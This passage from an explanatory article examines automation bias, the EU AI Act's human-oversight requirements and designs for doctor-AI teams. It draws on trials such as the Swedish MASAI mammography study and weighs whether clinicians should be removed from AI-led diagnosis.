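Fear of blame can also change how people use a machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked about 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or a cancer. In the bleeding case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleeding, but about half did if the AI had missed it too. Participants who were told how often the AI's alarms were false were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

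These people read a short description and did not hear witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. But a radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to agree with the AI whenever it flags something, because accepting a false alarm will usually lead to an unnecessary test, while wrongly dismissing a true one could lead to a lawsuit. This pressure would reduce under-reliance but also discourage radiologists from overriding the AI when they are right. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar effect in offices where people must file a report each time they override the machine. Some may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

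### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the text, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
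- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties but did not change the wording of Article 14. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, they will apply from December 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The listed uses include police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so the Act would probably cover a program like VioGén.

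Article 14 would not apply to many of the systems described earlier, even if they were used in Europe after those dates. The AI Act excludes military systems and leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to separate laws.

#### Gaps in the list

The article deals well with an overseer's power, since it requires ways to override and stop the system. It also covers part of the information an overseer needs, but Sterz and colleagues note that it mentions the system's output but not its input. A Spanish police officer could understand exactly what a low VioGén score means and still not know that the woman had been too frightened to answer fully.

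The article has no direct equivalent of motive, and its list omits time. Another part of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could meet that requirement by appointing an excellent doctor and still give the doctor far too many cases to check.

Article 14 sets its strictest requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This might have prevented the arrest in Detroit. However, police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not apply where a mistake would do the most damage.

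#### Can anyone comply with a duty of awareness?

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that Article 14 of the Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But the bias occurs at the hospital or police station where the system is used. Although the provider controls the design of the screen, it does not control the workload and management there, which also affect how much people rely on the machine.

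If the duty is read literally, a provider can easily meet it by putting a warning on the screen, explaining automation bias in the manual and offering a training course. But research that Green cites found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. A provider could therefore comply fully while overseers still accepted as many wrong outputs as before.

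A court might interpret the duty more broadly, because Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". The provider might then have to show that its design keeps over-reliance low. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that regulators could easily enforce this, because automation bias is hard to prove and many decisions have no known right answer.

It may be impossible to tell whether a machine's advice biased a doctor in a single case, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. Over many cases, a provider could measure the bias by hiding the machine's advice in some of them, as the trial with Spanish family doctors did. This works for scans, where later tests often show whether the diagnosis was right. It works less well for risk scores used to assign police protection, because the protection can change the outcome that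 the score predicts. A duty to measure the bias is therefore realistic as a test that some products must pass before sale, but not as a way to judge one official's decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias. That would at least define "aware" more clearly, but the standard on human oversight was still unfinished in October 2026.

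Before the Act, the European Parliament had warned that a human in the loop could not always correct a machine's errors, and that people who relied on machines would miss chances to practise their skills. The final Act leaves out that warning but keeps the duty of awareness. Since the 2026 amendment, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Union said the stricter duty had been a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

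## Designs meant to make the teams safer

Warning people about automation bias does little to prevent it, so some designers change how the team works instead. They can alter who judges first, which cases reach a second person, or how the machine's answer looks on the screen.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest change is to have the clinician record a diagnosis before the machine's answer appears. The answer then cannot shape the clinician's first impression, and any disagreement is visible. But people may stick with a first guess when the machine could have corrected it. In the heart-sound experiment, recording a diagnosis first did not protect against a failing machine.

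The best result in favour of having people judge before they see the AI's recommendation comes from teaching. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, asked trainee teachers at a Chinese university to read classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading. People who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of answering correctly when the recommendation was misleading. Their odds were 18% lower when it was correct, but that difference may be due to chance.

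That possible loss matters because real advice is usually right. Suppose people who see the advice at the start are right 80% of the time when it is correct and 30% when it is wrong. With Yan's odds, judging first would change these figures to about 77% and 45%, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the advice were wrong in more than about 18% of cases. The experiment was too small to tell whether the small loss under correct advice is just noise. If it is, judging first is better at any error rate.

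A medical trial gave a less favourable result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who made their own judgment first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most.

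GPT-4 scored close to 90% by itself, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so there was little bad advice for the design to protect people from. The trial's implementation of the design was also flawed. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the program along with the case, and these answers seem to have anchored its output. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the program had. The "second opinion" therefore often partly repeated the physician's own. Software could avoid this by producing its answer from the case alone and storing it until the physician has finished.

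The physicians who judged first recorded an answer before seeing the advice. After they saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### A second person for disagreements

In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the machine judge each case independently. If their answers match, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, because someone who has already given an answer may be a poor judge of whether the machine's answer is better.

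This design prevents the first person from deferring to the machine, and it uses the second person only when the first person and the machine are known to disagree. In the earlier set of 1,000 hypothetical cases, the person gets 800 right, the machine gets 880 right, and exactly one of them is right in 240. Suppose the second person is also right 80% of the time.

| Method | Human judgements needed | Correct decisions |
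|---|---:|---:|
| First person alone | 1,000 | 800 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 880 |
| Tree, if the two people's errors are unrelated | 1,240 | 912 |
| Tree, if the two people tend to make the same errors | 1,240 | 856 |

In the last row, the second person is right in 90% of the cases that the first person got right and in only 40% of the others. The second person's overall accuracy is still 80%, but they side with the first person's mistakes too often, and the tree does worse than the machine alone. Two doctors who trained together and read the same textbooks may well share mistakes in this way. A hospital would have to measure how often its doctors do so before relying on the tree.

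The tree also does not correct the 40 cases in which the first person and the machine are both wrong. If both clear a patient who has sepsis, no second person reviews the case. The tree requires a second person who is available in time, so a driver can't use it, and an emergency team often can't either.

Researchers have tested a similar design in breast screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe a Swedish study of 55,581 women in which a program could send a suspicious scan to a meeting of two radiologists. One radiologist plus the program found slightly more cancers than the usual two radiologists. AuntMinnie reports that replacing one radiologist with the program also reduced false positives. The study also tested adding the program to two radiologists, who could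 not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did even better, though it saves no reading time.

### Machines that pass on uncertain cases

A machine can also decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to a person, which computer scientists call learning to defer. This is meant to reduce fatigue and time pressure, because people no longer have to check hundreds of easy answers.

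Suppose a machine that would get 880 of 1,000 cases right decides only the 700 it is most confident about and passes the other 300 to a person. It gets 679 of its 700 right, and would have got 201 of the other 300 right. If the person gets 225 of those 300 right, the team gets 904 right in total. If the person gets only 180 right, the team gets 859, and the hospital would have done better to let the machine decide every case. The team does better than the machine alone only if the person is more accurate than the machine on the cases passed on. The person's overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because those cases are likely to be hard for people too.

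The 21 errors that the machine made confidently are the worst for this design because nobody looks at them. The quiz experiment described earlier gives little reason to expect a model's confidence to reveal them. People who see only hard cases may also get out of practice at recognising ordinary ones.

A machine can be trained to complement the person it works with. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder and others on detecting breast cancer cells in lymph nodes, in which a program learned to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to determine when to consult them.

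Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, worry that people will stop listening to such a specialist, because people tend to distrust a machine that contradicts them when they feel sure. They propose using two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be right where they are not, with a rule that picks which one gives the advice. Team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a single standard model. But the people in these tests were simulated, using formulas based on data about real people's accuracy and confidence. The simulation assumes that a confident person ignores advice anyway, so agreeing with that person can't make the team less accurate. In a hospital, a confident doctor who is wrong may be the one who most needs to hear an objection, and this design would reassure the doctor instead.

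### Explanations, confidence and nudges

Showing the machine's reasons might help people who accept wrong answers because they can't tell them from right ones, but the evidence is mixed at best. Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses gave conflicting results on whether explanations help, and the nurses who read notes alongside a misleading prediction were still misled. A model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis too, and checking an explanation can take as long as checking the case itself.

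A program can also show its confidence in each answer, which is quick to read. This helps only if the confidence is well calibrated, so that answers shown as 90% certain are right about nine times in ten, and if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A program that is right 88% of the time and displays 88% on every case is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't use that number to decide which cases to doubt.

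*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested nudges, which change how a choice appears without removing any option. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and confidence rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

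This is encouraging for something that takes a few seconds of a physician's time. But the two parts of the nudge were given together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The overall score also does not show whether some physicians became more suspicious of good advice.

A bigger doubt is that the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, models trained on much the same text may make it too, and the traffic light would then be green despite the error. A follow-up study could settle this by collecting errors that ChatGPT made on its own and counting how many the light flags.

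### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The strongest evidence for any design comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, which tested several of these ideas together on real patients at four sites in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10.

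Radiologists could see the program's risk score from the start, but its marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the end of the reading. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early to create a "beneficial bias" that would make readers slower to raise an alarm over a low-risk scan and slower to dismiss a high-risk one. This deliberately uses anchoring, which other designers try to prevent. The risk is reasonable when the score is good, but if the program gives a cancer a low score, the only person who looks at the scan has been biased toward seeing no cancer.

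*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the earlier counts. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
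| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false positives. According to Sánchez, the gain was smaller among the first 80,033 women, at 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI against 5.1 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because the radiologists learned to work with the program and came to trust it more. Growing trust can also lead to complacency, and the trial ended too soon to show how the trend would develop.

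The program marked 655 scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. About 400 women avoided a recall because a radiologist disagreed with the program, which largely explains the low number of false positives.

The result may not hold in other settings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the study involved one country, one type of scanner, one program and fairly experienced radiologists, who also knew which group each scan belonged to. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method.

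### Why cancers found are not yet deaths avoided

Finding a cancer saves a woman's life only if the cancer would otherwise have killed her and earlier treatment prevents her death. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to unnecessary surgery. Other cancers would have been just as curable at the next screening.

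The interval cancers were supposed to help with this question, because a program that finds dangerous cancers early should leave fewer to appear later. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, with fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer aggressive ones (43 against 59). The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so ecancer's report goes too far in saying that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, rightly calls the fall nonsignificant. The trial aimed only to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure, and it did.

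Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. If both groups started with the same number of cancers, about 65 of the extra ones would not have surfaced in that time under standard screening. The next screening round might have found them at a later stage, or they may have been overdiagnosed. Leaving out all 65 would lower the share of cancers found at screening in the AI group from 80.5% to about 77%, still above the standard group's 73.8%.

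Many of the 65 were probably worth finding. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. They included more of the dangerous triple-negative type (16 against 6), with no increase in the mildest kind of early growth. The expert panel considers this a real benefit. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* also notes that mammography is the only screening test shown to reduce deaths from breast cancer, so finding more of the same cancers earlier should help. The number of lives saved is unknown. The next screening rounds will show whether advanced cancers become rarer, but the effect on deaths will take longer to measure.

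### The case for removing the person

If a machine is more accurate than a doctor, letting the doctor overrule it may cause deaths. The strongest recent evidence comes from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

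*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation, which uses 304 hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file plays the patient and the laboratory, and gives a finding only when asked for it. Another model grades the diagnosis against the published answer. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests.

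If the machine's errors on the hard cases were unrelated to the physicians', only the machine would be right in about 53% of those cases, and only the physician in about 6%. For overrides to correct as many errors as they introduced, a physician would have to be nearly nine times as likely to overrule the machine when only the physician was right as when only the machine was. Few people in the experiments described so far came close to that ratio.

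The gap is smaller in other comparisons. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model was right or close to right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%. Park (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, repeats TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases as hard as Microsoft's. A hospital choosing between MAI-DxO and its own specialists therefore can't rely on the 36%. The emergency results are harder to dismiss because generalists do see such patients first.

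Removing the person would also free scarce staff. In MASAI, roughly 70% of scans had a low score of 1 to 7. If nobody had read those scans, radiologists would have avoided about another 37,000 of the 61,248 readings they did.

### What simulated cases leave out

Testing a program on a few hundred cases gives little information about rare failures. If it makes a bizarre and deadly mistake once in 1,000 patients, there is only about a one-in-four chance that the mistake will appear in 304 cases, but it would happen about 1,000 times among a million patients. A person who knows little about rare diseases may still notice when the machine proposes something absurd.

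The simulation also protects the machine from wrong data. When someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, the model playing the laboratory invents a result that fits the rest of the case. This sensibly avoids giving hints, and physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses found problems in only eight. But real laboratories mix up samples, and real patients forget what they have taken or are too frightened to say. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks far sicker than expected from the numbers. A machine can also misread correct data. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the program described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever. It classed the temperature as too low for a fever only after a physician objected that the case did not mention one.

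A clinic that keeps its radiologists can still read scans when the software fails. In MASAI, software failures left 342 scans without an analysis, and radiologists read them in the usual way.

A program also repeats its errors at every site, and an update can change those errors overnight. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the older of two versions of a mammography program gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. This update was an improvement, but a bad one could go unnoticed for a long time because a missed breast cancer may take two years to become apparent.

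Suppose a program reads a million scans a year without any radiologist, five in every 1,000 women have cancer, and an update lowers the program's sensitivity from 80% to 70%. It would miss 500 more cancers a year. If radiologists read a random 5% of the scans without seeing the program's answers, and found three-quarters of the cancers it missed, they would find about 56 missed cancers a year after the update, up from 38 before it. That increase could reveal the problem long before all the missed cancers that surface between screenings had been diagnosed. The radiologists would read 50,000 scans a year, which would also keep them in practice.

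A person may therefore be more useful checking a sample of the machine's decisions than approving each one. But that is acceptable only once the machine's error rate is known from real patients, and diagnosis has no record comparable to the millions of driverless miles behind Waymo's taxis. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* makes a similar point about the OpenAI study, which tested lists of possible diagnoses, not the management of patients. MAI-DxO's first real test will be a study in the emergency department and wards of a Boston hospital. The evidence for mammography is much better, but it supports keeping one radiologist on every scan, since that is what MASAI tested.
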